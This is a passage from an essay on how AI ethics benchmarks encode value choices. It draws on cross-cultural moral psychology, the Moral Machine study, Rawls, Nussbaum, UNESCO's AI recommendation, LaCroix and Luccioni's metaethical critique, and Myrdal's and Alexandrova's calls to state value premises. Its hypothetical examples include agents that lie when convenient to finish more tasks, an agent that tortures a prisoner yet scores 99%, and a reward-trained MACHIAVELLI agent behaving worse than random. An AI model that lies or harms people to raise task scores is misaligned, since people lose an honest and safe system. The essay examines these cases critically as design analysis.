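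In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer program to extend the search to 256 societies. They built a dictionary of words and phrases for each value, such as "split the difference" for fairness, and counted how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Region explained less than 6% of the variation in each of the seven counts. People around the world therefore seem to discuss similar moral topics, but a word count cannot distinguish approval from a passing mention. In paragraphs that people had already coded, the program correctly flagged 110 as about family values and wrongly flagged another 469. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human coders found it in 15%.

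Alfano and colleagues found other apparent exceptions. One ethnographer reported that Bedouin regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as something to be proud of, and another that the !Kung of southern Africa placed no value on fighting and admired healers instead. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show one cooperative value competing with another. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because admired theft can always be counted as bravery outranking property. This explanation also doesn't help a benchmark designer decide whether an agent that takes cattle from a rival camp has done wrong.

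### Shared values, different rankings

Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly each society held each value, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others doing the reverse. In a published comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

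Suppose two villages both approve of helping family and helping the group, but one puts family first and the other puts the group first. In each village, a household robot can give the last of the well water to its family's sick grandmother or leave it for everyone. If we use the MoralityGym weights of 200 for the higher norm and 1 for the lower, giving her the water scores 200/201 (about 0.995) in the first village and 1/201 (about 0.005) in the second. A study that recorded only which values people approve of would find that the two villages agreed completely.

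People can also disagree about a ranking for reasons that have little to do with culture. Another comment on the study, by the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describes an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other, and the two could be paid equally or in proportion to their work. The player who had worked more thought proportional pay was fairer, while the other thought equal pay was. If a benchmark's designers had asked only one player, they would have gotten a clear answer about fairness and missed the dispute.

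### The same order of approval, but different rates

Trolley problems come closer to what a benchmark scores, because respondents judge a particular action. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people to three versions. In Switch, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a man into the trolley's path to save the five. Loop also involves diverting the trolley, but the five survive only because the body of the person on the side track stops it.

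In every country, approval of the sacrifice was highest for Switch and lowest for Footbridge. Across countries, approval averaged 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues think this shared order reflects basic features of human thinking rather than local norms. Their participants were volunteers on a popular website, about a third of them young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not describe whole countries. High approval is not limited to such people, though, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a farming population in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save five.

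A shared order does not produce shared labels. Consider two invented countries.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 90% | 82% | 62% |
| Second country | 72% | 62% | 40% |

Both countries have the same order, but a benchmark that uses majority vote would label the push permissible in the first country and forbidden in the second. In the real data, Americans were much more willing than Chinese participants to approve the sacrifice. Because the average for Footbridge is close to half, a small change in who answers could reverse the label.

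Approval was also higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Earlier research found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and Awad and colleagues suggest that approval is lower where lost friends are hard to replace because looking untrustworthy does more harm there. If this is right, some of the variation reflects social pressure on what people say or come to believe, so a designer should hesitate to treat even a large majority's answer as correct.

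A benchmark could rely on the shared order instead of the rates by testing whether a system judges that pushing someone needs a stronger justification than pulling a lever. People in all 42 countries seem to make that distinction, although a strict utilitarian would reject it when the death tolls are the same. A system could pass this test whether or not it judged that an agent on a footbridge should push.

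### What the Moral Machine clusters mean

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a much larger study on the same website, collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories about a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Each decision spared one group and killed another. The groups could differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing the road legally.

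The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared younger characters about 49 percentage points more often than older ones. Each choice spared exactly one group, so even for one of the study's three strongest preferences, roughly 25% of decisions went the other way and favoured the older group. Some of those choices will have depended on other details, such as who was crossing illegally.

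Awad and colleagues then sorted 130 countries into three clusters with similar preferences, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The labels match geography only loosely, since the Southern cluster includes France as well as Latin America, and the Eastern cluster includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia.

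Clusters can make disagreement look greater than it is. The researchers standardised each country's preferences by measuring how far each was from the average, relative to the typical difference between countries. If 70% to 74% of people in every country would save the younger group, this method would still separate a "low" cluster from a "high" one, even though a large majority in both gave the same answer.

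The clusters also describe national averages, so they don't show disagreement within each country. Among the roughly 490,000 visitors who provided personal information, none of the six characteristics the researchers examined, including sex, income and religious views, reversed a preference. But people in the same group can still disagree. If, for example, 70% of men and 80% of women would save a woman over a man, most people of each sex share that preference, but about a quarter of people reject it.

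A public authority may also decide not to follow the majority. In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving published a rule against distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not adopt the public's preference for sparing the young, but should be ready to explain why they reject it. A benchmark that used Moral Machine responses as its labels would penalize a car for obeying the German rule.

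### When is an accident an excuse?

Benchmark designers also have to decide how to treat accidents. The No Killing dilemma in Craftax counts every dead cow, whatever the agent intended or expected, which lawyers would call strict liability.

Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, studied eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or subsistence farmers, along with communities in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. Participants judged what people did in short stories. In one, a man puts insecticide into the local water supply, either knowing that it is poisonous or believing that it is safe. In another, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looks like his own. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused the honest mistakes. In some of the other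 societies, people judged poisoning the water by mistake to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as doing it knowingly.

Clark Barrett, who led the study, later argued against reading it as dividing cultures into those that care about intentions and those that don't. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that people in all ten societies accepted some excuses for hitting a man, including self-defence. Societies differed in how much an actor's intention changed their judgments, but differences in how they judged particular acts, such as theft and poisoning, accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the data.

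Barrett and Saxe give an example from Madagascar, where many people believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. In *Mental states*, a review of the research, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) similarly regard cultural differences as adjustments to a moral psychology that all humans share. They also describe wide variation within single countries. English courts require proof of intent for many serious crimes, but may hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. In one American study, strong partisans gave less weight to good excuses when the wrongdoer came from the other side.

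Suppose a care robot gives a patient contaminated water from a bottle that someone else mislabelled. A benchmark that scores the harm would record a violation, but one that scores the decision by the information available to the robot would not. People in all ten societies would probably understand why the label matters, but they would disagree about how much it excuses the robot.

The setting of a story can also affect moral judgments. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority said it was acceptable. This held in both small-scale and large-scale societies. Designers who ask people in one country to label stories set in another may collect milder judgments only because the events seem remote.

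### Do the questionnaires measure the same thing?

A designer who wanted to set a benchmark's weights by public opinion might use a questionnaire, and the best-known candidate is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) explains that the theory behind it proposes five universal moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Comparing countries makes sense only if the questions work in the same way in each of them, which psychologists call measurement invariance. They commonly model a person's answer to a question as

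$$x = a + b\,\theta + e$$

Here $\theta$ is how much a person cares about something, such as loyalty, $b$ is how much the answer changes with $\theta$, $a$ is how readily people agree with the question regardless of $\theta$, and $e$ is random error. Suppose people in two countries care equally about loyalty, with $\theta = 3$ and $b = 1$ in both. If $a$ is 0 in the first country but 1 in the second, perhaps because the translated question sounds milder, the average answers will be 3 and 4. The second country will look more loyal only because people there agree with the question more readily. If $b$ also differs, the same gap between two people's scores will reflect a different gap in how much they care about loyalty in each country.

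In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz studied answers from 30 societies. They found the same five concerns in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies, but different values of $b$. In *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* (2020), Iurino and Saucier found that the five-part structure did not fit the data well. Either result makes it risky to copy national scores into a benchmark as weights.

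*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, presents a revised questionnaire with six foundations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which the study of 60 societies had combined in its fairness category. The researchers first tried out the questions on 840 people from the United States and India.

Questionnaires and codebooks also tend to find only the values that researchers thought to include. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether the leading frameworks cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. It starts instead from lists of acts that people in traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment.

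Scoring people's reasons instead of their verdicts has the same problem. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg arranged moral reasoning in stages, with appeals to abstract principles at the top. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* reports that people from collectivist cultures more often appeal to convention, which Kohlberg ranked lower. The review rejects the explanation that their moral development is incomplete and describes his supposedly universal morality as typically Western. A benchmark makes a similar choice if it gives more credit for citing a general right than for citing a daughter's duty to her parents.

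### Which agreement is strong enough to use?

This evidence leaves room for tests that nearly everyone would accept, such as the one with the household robot and the falling child. People can agree about this case because the stakes are so unequal. Knowing only that they approve of protecting children and of keeping a house clean would not have shown which they put first.

Designers who want to rely on agreement should therefore survey people in the places where the system will operate, and ask them about the conflict that the benchmark contains. Even then, the majority might be wrong. If most people in a town approved of beating servants, their approval would be a poor reason to teach a household robot that beating servants is acceptable.

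### Agreeing on rights without agreeing on reasons

Some values may belong in every benchmark even if surveys find that people disagree about them. Philosophers have tried to justify such a minimum set of values by looking for principles that people with different moral outlooks could all have good reason to accept.

Rawls called agreement of this kind an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens of a free society will always hold conflicting religious and philosophical views, but can support the same basic political principles. A Christian might defend religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, a follower of Kant because people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, in which each side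 tolerated the other only because it could not win.

The distinction applies to companies that share a benchmark. If each company accepts a test against humiliating users because it thinks humiliation is wrong, the test should survive a change in the market, but it may not if the companies accept it only to avoid bad publicity.

Rawls developed his principles for a democratic society and then asked whether reasonable doctrines could support them, rather than deriving them from opinion surveys. Critics can object that consensus is easier to reach if the philosopher decides which doctrines are reasonable. Rawls asked for less when he considered the whole world in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). His list of human rights there includes subsistence, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not a right to democratic government.

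Governments had faced the same question after the Second World War. Curry and colleagues quote a 1947 statement in which the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned that people in one society may consider antisocial what people in another consider a human right. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, was then asking thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part, recalled that someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters explained that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

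The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also leaves some reasons out. Some delegates wanted the first article to mention God, and an earlier version said that nature had endowed human beings with reason and conscience. The final article says that human beings have reason and conscience, without saying where these came from. The Declaration passed in December 1948 with 48 votes for, none against and eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, while Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that right as compatible with Islam. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

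Maritain expected disagreement to return when people had to decide how the rights should limit one another. A benchmark can list privacy and safety without explaining why either matters. But suppose an agent could prevent a suicide by reading a patient's private messages. Someone who values privacy only because leaks cause harm will probably let the agent read the messages if it can keep them secret, while someone who thinks people have a right to control their private lives may object even if nothing leaks.

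### A minimum that leaves room for difference

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a more detailed minimum. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities, which are things people are able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length, having bodily integrity, forming relationships and taking part in political choices. She argues that everyone should reach a threshold level of each. She also holds that a government cannot compensate people for being below one threshold by giving them more of something else, so a weighted sum would misrepresent her view.

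Nussbaum keeps the list general so that societies can specify it differently. She also argues that universal values need not be imposed from outside. People within a culture argue about its customs, and those who speak for "our traditions" are often the people who benefit from them. A widow whose in-laws forbid her to work outside the home may belong to the culture as much as they do and want the custom to end.

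Her argument is a good reason to distrust a benchmark that is presented as representing a culture but draws only on the views of its most powerful members. The minimum still needs to be specified, though. The term "bodily integrity" does not settle whether a nursing robot may hold the arm of a confused patient who keeps pulling out a drip.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, also sets a minimum but leaves some room for interpretation. Its core values include respect for human rights and dignity, and it says that people have equal worth regardless of age, sex, religion and other characteristics. It also says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance and that, as a rule, humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

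The Recommendation acknowledges that its values and principles may conflict in practice, and calls for an assessment of the context when they do, within the limits of human rights. A benchmark designer can therefore take a few prohibitions from it but will still have to rank many of the remaining values. Agreement on the text also doesn't guarantee that governments will act alike, since several that adopted it run extensive surveillance programmes.

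### Does stating a minimum weaken it?

Someone who believes in a universal moral minimum might worry about asking designers to state a benchmark's value choices. If designers list dignity as a choice, they may suggest that others could reasonably leave it out. A company whose system humiliates prisoners could then pick a benchmark that omits dignity and advertise the result, and the people who most need protection would lose it.

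The scoring method can also weaken a benchmark's protection of dignity. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally weighted scenarios, one of which tests whether an agent will torture a prisoner for information. An agent that tortures the prisoner but gets full marks everywhere else scores 99%. An agent that refuses to torture but loses all the marks in five disputed cases about sharing food scores 95%. If the benchmark instead makes refusing to torture a condition of passing, the first agent fails regardless of its other marks.

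Benchmark designers can state a moral minimum without making it optional. Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable, and a later article prevents parliament from amending that principle. Its drafters wrote the value down to protect it. Designers can likewise say that their ban on torture is a minimum, give their reasons, and offer no setting that turns it off. If they leave the ban unwritten, users will have a harder time checking whether it covers threats or sleep deprivation.

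A fixed minimum can also go too far, because designers might call a rule "non-negotiable" when they simply prefer it. The German ban on choosing victims by age is a hard case. If popular agreement justifies a minimum, the ban looks weak, because most Moral Machine visitors favoured the young. Equal dignity could justify the ban despite that preference, but its defenders would then have to argue that saving a child over an elderly person violates equality. A short minimum is easier to defend than a long one, and rules against torture and slavery need less argument than the age ban does.

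Ghasemi and Crowley also treat some values as non-negotiable. In the architecture they propose, each decision must first pass a "Deontic Guard", which filters for non-negotiable constraints. A "Context Router" then chooses between a policy based on virtue and one that aims for the best outcomes. They also recommend formal methods, which use logic to verify that a policy obeys a rule. Such verification works only if someone has written the rule precisely, so the non-negotiable constraints are the part of the system that most needs to be stated explicitly.

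They describe the guard's constraints as concerning safety and do not say whether dignity is one of them. Where dignity is placed could greatly change how a robot acts. Suppose a care robot could prevent an infection by washing a patient who has refused help. If the guard forbids undressing anyone who refuses, the robot will leave the patient alone, whatever the medical benefit. If designers leave dignity to the later stage, the robot may respect the refusal when the router selects the virtue policy and override it when the router selects the other policy.

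## Does the case for stating values depend on there being no universal moral truth?

Designers who ban torture in a benchmark and offer no way to turn the ban off probably believe that torture is wrong everywhere. If the only reason to state a benchmark's values were that no moral view is correct for everyone, these designers would have no reason to state theirs. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to giving that reason in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (preprint 2022; published in *AI and Ethics*, 2025). They argue that nobody can benchmark ethics, because researchers are not entitled to assume that there are moral facts to measure. They recommend talking about values instead, and saying whose values they are.

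### From ground truth to somebody's values

The main argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark works by comparing a system's answers with a ground truth.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs a moral ground truth, a set of answers that really are morally correct.
3. A moral ground truth exists only if moral realism is true.
4. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so researchers can't take it for granted.
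5. Researchers who say they are benchmarking ethics are therefore entitled to claim only that they are measuring agreement with somebody's values.

Moral realism is the view that moral facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks. A realist who says that murder is wrong means that it would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. LaCroix and Luccioni say that benchmark designers also have to assume that people can find out what the moral facts are.

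Philosophers who reject moral realism disagree about what people are doing when they make moral claims, such as when a nurse says, "It is wrong to humiliate a patient."

| View | What the nurse is doing | What an answer key could record |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Stating a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion | The moral fact |
| Relativism | Stating something that is true or false relative to a culture or framework | What is wrong by the standards of that culture or framework |
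| Non-cognitivism | Expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, which is neither true nor false | Who has the attitude |
| Error theory | Trying to state a moral fact and failing, because there are none | What people mistakenly believe |

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example of a misused standard is the Moral Machine survey. Researchers could turn it into a benchmark by scoring driverless cars on how closely their choices match the public's. But the survey only describes what people say they want a car to do. Concluding from this that a car ought to do it means deriving an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers since David Hume have considered a mistake in logic. The survey's creators presented it as descriptive, but LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that three of them also used the data to propose automating ethical decisions by a kind of vote. A company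 could train a car on the survey, test it against the same survey, and advertise it as more ethical than a rival's.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if there are no moral facts, no data about morality can be accurate, and the best anyone can collect is data about preferences or conventions. One objection is that a benchmark doesn't need its subject to exist. Unicorns aren't real, yet a vision system can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses, and a benchmark can score it. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the pictures are real and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn, so the labels can be accurate. They accept that it may be possible to benchmark conventions, but they object that researchers who did so would be measuring a substitute while claiming to measure ethics.

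This answer involves a large concession. Nearly everyone agrees that a household robot should catch a falling child, so a label to that effect reports how people use the word "should" about as accurately as a unicorn label reports how they use the word "unicorn". The label can't establish that people are right. The objection therefore applies more to the benchmark's name than to the measurement.

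### Does "contested" support "impossible"?

Philosophers disagree about moral realism. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned toward realism and 26% toward anti-realism. Researchers who treat realism as settled are therefore claiming too much, but they may still be measuring ethics. When a jury is split over whether a man stole a car, there is still a fact about whether he did, and some of the jurors are right. Similarly, if realism is true and a benchmark's labels match the moral facts, the benchmark measures how well systems track those facts, even if its designers can't prove that it does.

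LaCroix and Luccioni take no side on whether moral realism is true, so they need a separate argument that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if it were. They argue that an AI system in the real world faces a potentially infinite number of situations, so no dataset can include them all, and some of the rare situations it leaves out will be dangerous. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a self-driving car or care robot in an unfamiliar situation can kill someone.

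Rare situations make it hard to certify a system. Suppose an agent gets through 1,000 randomly chosen situations without a violation. By a standard statistical rule, we can be about 95% confident that its true violation rate is below 0.3%. A rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 violations in a million decisions. The calculation also holds only if the test situations resemble the ones the agent will meet, and runaway trolley scenarios do not.

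Driving tests and object-recognition benchmarks have the same limits, yet nobody concludes that driving ability is impossible to measure. An agent that commits 200 violations in the 1,000 situations is worse in those situations than one that commits none. Rare situations make a high score weak evidence of safety, and so a poor reason to call a system "ethical", but the score still measures how the system behaves in the situations tested.

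There could also be a moral ground truth without realism. If relativism is true, moral questions have correct answers relative to each framework. About a fifth of the philosophers who answered a more detailed question in the same survey were constructivists, who think that moral truths depend on something like what people would agree to under fair conditions. A procedure such as Rawls's original position could supply correct answers without any moral facts that exist independently of human reasoning. Some philosophers who think moral claims express attitudes, such as Simon Blackburn, argue that we can still call those claims true.

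Designers would have trouble finding the right answers even if all philosophers were moral realists. Among respondents, 32% favoured deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, with some choosing more than one. They were also divided on Footbridge, where 56% said not to push the man and 22% said to push him. LaCroix and Luccioni write that moral dilemmas have no right answer, by design, but most of these philosophers evidently thought that this one does, though they disagreed about what it is. So a designer who is certain that moral facts exist still has to choose whose account of them to put in the answer key.

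The point about "is" and "ought" needs a similar qualification. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes a reply by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Perhaps no value judgment follows logically from facts, but no scientific theory follows logically from observations either, and observations can still be evidence for a theory. A realist can likewise treat people's moral judgments as evidence, as a court treats testimony. Courts consider who the witnesses are and whether they had a reason to lie, so a realist who relies on the judgments of 500 crowdworkers should want to know who they were, what they read, and whether they had an incentive to answer quickly.

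### Are values "unambiguously relative"?

LaCroix and Luccioni propose asking which values a system is aligned with instead of whether it is ethical. They prefer this question because values, unlike ethics, are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who discusses them has to say whose values they are.

The word "values" has two meanings. It can refer to what somebody cares about. Values in this sense are obviously relative to a person or group, and a realist can agree that a slaveholder's values differed from an abolitionist's. But "values" can also refer to what is worth caring about, whether or not a particular society honours it. The claim that values in this second sense are relative is a position in metaethics, the study of what morality is, and it is as controversial as realism. We can take cultural differences seriously without accepting that claim, since a realist can think that we owe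 everyone respect and that people show respect differently in different places.

If LaCroix and Luccioni mean only what people care about, their claim is true, but they still face the question they hoped to avoid. A system perfectly aligned with a slaveholder's values would count as fully aligned, and we would still want to know whether anyone should use it. They seem to recognise this, since they criticise AI researchers for neglecting the question of which values are appropriate. They also argue that even if utilitarianism were the correct theory, researchers would have to ask "utility for whom?" A classical utilitarian would answer that everyone affected counts equally. Hard questions about animals and future people would remain, but the theory doesn't let each researcher pick a favourite group.

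These criticisms do not undermine their practical advice that researchers should not call a model ethical unless they explicitly define the word. A moral realist can follow that advice without accepting that values are relative.

### Naming the reference

A benchmark can also avoid the argument about moral facts by making a smaller claim. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that researchers often confuse. One is to predict how a population would judge a moral question. In symbols, the system has to match

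$$P(j \mid q, \pi)$$

which is the probability of each judgment $j$ on question $q$ among the people in population $\pi$. The other task is to apply a named moral theory. Here the system receives a question and a theory $T$, and has to produce a judgment together with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of $T$ and the relevant features of the case.

In a hypothetical case, a dying man asks a care robot whether his estranged son has called. The son has not. Seventy percent of the hospital's patients think the robot must tell the truth, and 30 percent think it may lie. One system predicts this split exactly but can't give a reason for either answer. Another, told to apply a simple form of utilitarianism, concludes that the robot may lie because the lie will comfort the man and nobody will find out. That conclusion follows from the theory, but most of the patients disagree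 with it.

Researchers can check the prediction against a survey and the derivation against the theory's principles without settling whether moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument therefore doesn't apply to a benchmark that names its population or its theory. But such a benchmark supports only narrower claims. A company could say that its robot's answers come closest to the judgments of 400 patients in one hospital, but not that its robot is the most ethical on the market. Those patients may be right about lying, which would make the robot's answers morally correct too, but nobody can learn that from the score.

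A benchmark also has to name its values accurately. Kierans and colleagues criticise one benchmark whose designers described moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but scored models by patterns from Moral Foundations Theory, which describes what people tend to care about. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both care a great deal about harm, but the utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Answers that emphasise harm therefore don't show that a model can apply either principle. Even naming a theory isn't always enough. Kierans and colleagues note that researchers have no shared, detailed representation of consequentialism, so a model might do well on one benchmark's version of it and badly on another's.

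### Why a moral realist should want the standard stated

Even if there is a universal moral truth, readers need to know which values a benchmark's scores are based on. Temperature doesn't depend on anyone's opinion either, but a reading of 30 is useless without the scale, since it means a hot day in Celsius and freezing weather in Fahrenheit. In MoralityGym, an agent scores about 0.8 for pushing a bystander under a trolley if the designers put "minimise harm" first. A reader who is certain that pushing him is wrong everywhere might be pleased with that score if they didn't know the designers' ranking.

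The economist Gunnar Myrdal made a similar argument about social science in *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of the position of Black Americans. He observed that even a measure as plain as "real wages" depends on choices about what people need. Suppose a worker's pay rises by 10% while food prices rise by 20% and clothing prices stay the same. If food makes up 70% of the budget used for the index, prices have risen by 14% and the worker's pay buys about 3.5% less than before. If food makes up 30%, prices have risen by only 6% and the pay buys about 3.8% more. The prices and the arithmetic are correct in both cases. Myrdal thought that there was no ideal index and that researchers had to choose the weights according to the purpose of the study.

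He concluded that researchers should write down their "value premises", the value judgments their work relies on. Readers can then see that a practical conclusion follows from both the data and the premises, and judge how far to trust it. In MACHIAVELLI, for example, the verdict that lying to three guards is worse than killing one depends on the premise that every violation counts the same. A reader who rejects that premise can reject the conclusion and still use the data. If the designers published only the totals, the reader would have to accept or reject everything.

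Myrdal also warned that editors who noticed bias in a study often believed they could remove it by softening a few expressions or cutting the practical conclusions, although the bias had entered when the researchers planned the work. LaCroix and Luccioni's change of vocabulary carries the same risk. Designers who rename an ethics benchmark a "values benchmark" improve little if they still don't say who wrote the labels.

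Myrdal was not a moral realist. His later article *The place of values in social policy* (1972) stresses that valuation is subjective. One of his rules for value premises is that they can't be self-evident or generally valid and can only be hypotheses. A realist would reject that rule, but the others don't depend on it. They call for premises that are specific, consistent, feasible, and relevant to what real people care about. People can also state premises they believe are true, as geometers did with Euclid's axioms for two thousand years.

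Realists also have a particular interest in finding mistakes, because on their view a benchmark's standard can be wrong even if everyone who uses it approves of it. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) show how an unnoticed mistake can spread by comparing machine learning benchmarks with IQ tests. If a school gives more teaching to children with high scores, those children will probably do better later, and the test will appear to have predicted their success. Benchmarks can likewise fulfil their own predictions, because developers put money and effort into the kinds of model that score well, which improves those models and leaves the alternatives further behind.

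Suppose a benchmark's designers forget to penalize lying. Agents that lie when convenient will finish more tasks and rise in the rankings, and other developers will copy how they were built. After a few years, an honest agent may look like a failure. Anyone who believes lying is wrong would want the missing penalty to be visible from the start.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that designers can't avoid value judgments by being neutral. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Nobody can test a system on every possible task, so designers have to decide which abilities matter. They also have to decide what a score should predict, such as performance at work or in a hospital. A realist might think there is a correct answer about which abilities matter, but designers must still use their judgment to find it. Blili-Hamelin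 and Hancox-Li recommend discussing these judgments in a benchmark's documentation, in an impact statement or in the paper that introduces it. They also keep a role for neutrality, since only evidence should determine the results once designers have settled what to measure and why.

### Who gets to object

Stating values matters most to people who had no part in choosing them. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that car buyers may prefer a vehicle that always puts its passengers first. A manufacturer could build that preference into a test and use the results to sell cars. Pedestrians would bear the risk, and unless they knew about the preference, they would have nothing specific to object to.

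Alexandrova studies the same difficulty in research on well-being. She calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because researchers first have to decide what it means for a life to go well. Some psychologists measure the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and others look for signs of flourishing, such as competence and a sense of meaning. One study she cites found that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so a government that wants to know whether economic growth makes people better off would get a different answer from each measure.

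"This training method makes agents behave more ethically" is a mixed claim too. Alexandrova warns that researchers who make such claims may impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have adopted a standard at all. As an example of the second problem, she recalls an economist at the UK Treasury who declared that "evaluation" simply means cost-benefit analysis.

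Alexandrova proposes three rules: researchers should state their value assumptions, check whether the result holds under rival assumptions and, if it doesn't, consult the people concerned. Sometimes the second rule is enough, as with the reward-trained agent in MACHIAVELLI, which did worse than a random agent however one weighs killing against lying. When the result does depend on the weights, Alexandrova wants researchers, users and members of the public to discuss the options together. Her model is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing.

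Alexandrova says her rules are open both to people who think moral claims state facts and to people who don't. For a realist, the pedestrians' objection may reveal a mistake about what manufacturers owe to people outside their cars. An anti-realist can't describe the objection that way, but can still say that the manufacturer has put strangers at risk on terms they would refuse.

### Disclosing a choice does not justify it

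A benchmark might state openly that it ranks a nursing home's convenience above its residents' consent, and that would still be a terrible choice. Critics can fairly worry that designers will publish a list of values and consider their moral work done.

Alexandrova agrees that stating values openly does not prevent researchers from imposing them, so she adds consultation. Myrdal also did more than disclose his values. He had hoped to analyse his data under several sets of value premises, but for lack of time and space he did so at only a few points. He acknowledges in *An American Dilemma* that this made the choice of a single set very important, and he gave reasons for choosing the "American Creed", the ideals of liberty and equality that Americans themselves professed.

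The eight-unit limit on wood in Craftax shows the difference between disclosing a value choice and justifying it. Singh and colleagues disclosed the number and gave an experimental reason for it, so a reader can tell that they didn't give a moral one. A moral justification would need a different reason, for instance that the forest grows back eight units per episode.

A view about moral truth does make a difference here. A realist will want an argument that the limit is correct. A relativist may be satisfied by evidence that it fits the standards of the community that owns the forest. Alexandrova looks for a fair procedure and would not require its participants to have found the true theory of well-being. A designer may be unable to meet all three demands, but none of these critics can assess the limit if it is secret.

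### Does every value statement need another one to explain it?

Suppose the designers of a hospital benchmark write that agents must treat patients with dignity. A reader asks what dignity requires, and the designers answer that agents must not humiliate patients. The reader then asks what counts as humiliation. If every explanation contains a word that needs explaining, it seems the designers can never finish stating their values.

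Alexandrova raises a version of this problem when she discusses the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who wanted scientists to study what follows from a value standard without endorsing it. A psychologist following Nagel would say, "If well-being is good functioning over a whole life, then happiness can impede it," and let philosophers or voters decide whether well-being is good functioning. Alexandrova replies that value judgments can't be confined to the beginning of a study. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness still have to decide what makes happiness authentic, and then how to measure that. She adds that scientists learn about values from their work. For example, psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they had seen what happened to orphans in institutions.

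This is a good objection to writing the value statement only once, before the technical work begins. Designers make value choices until they assign the last label, so they have to keep adding to the statement. But Alexandrova's own first rule requires disclosure, and she does not conclude that it is hopeless.

When a program scores a benchmark, the explanations end with what the program computes. Craftax, for example, applies the "proportional force" rule by counting tiles. A reader can object, as Singh and colleagues themselves do, that distance is a poor measure of threat, but only because the standard is clear. The program alone would be a poor value statement, since few patients or nurses could read it, but it settles any question that the written explanation leaves open.

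Readers also need only as much detail as their decision requires. Myrdal asked for value premises to be as specific as the task demands. Someone choosing a robot for a children's ward, for example, may need to know how a benchmark treats lying to a frightened child, but not theft.

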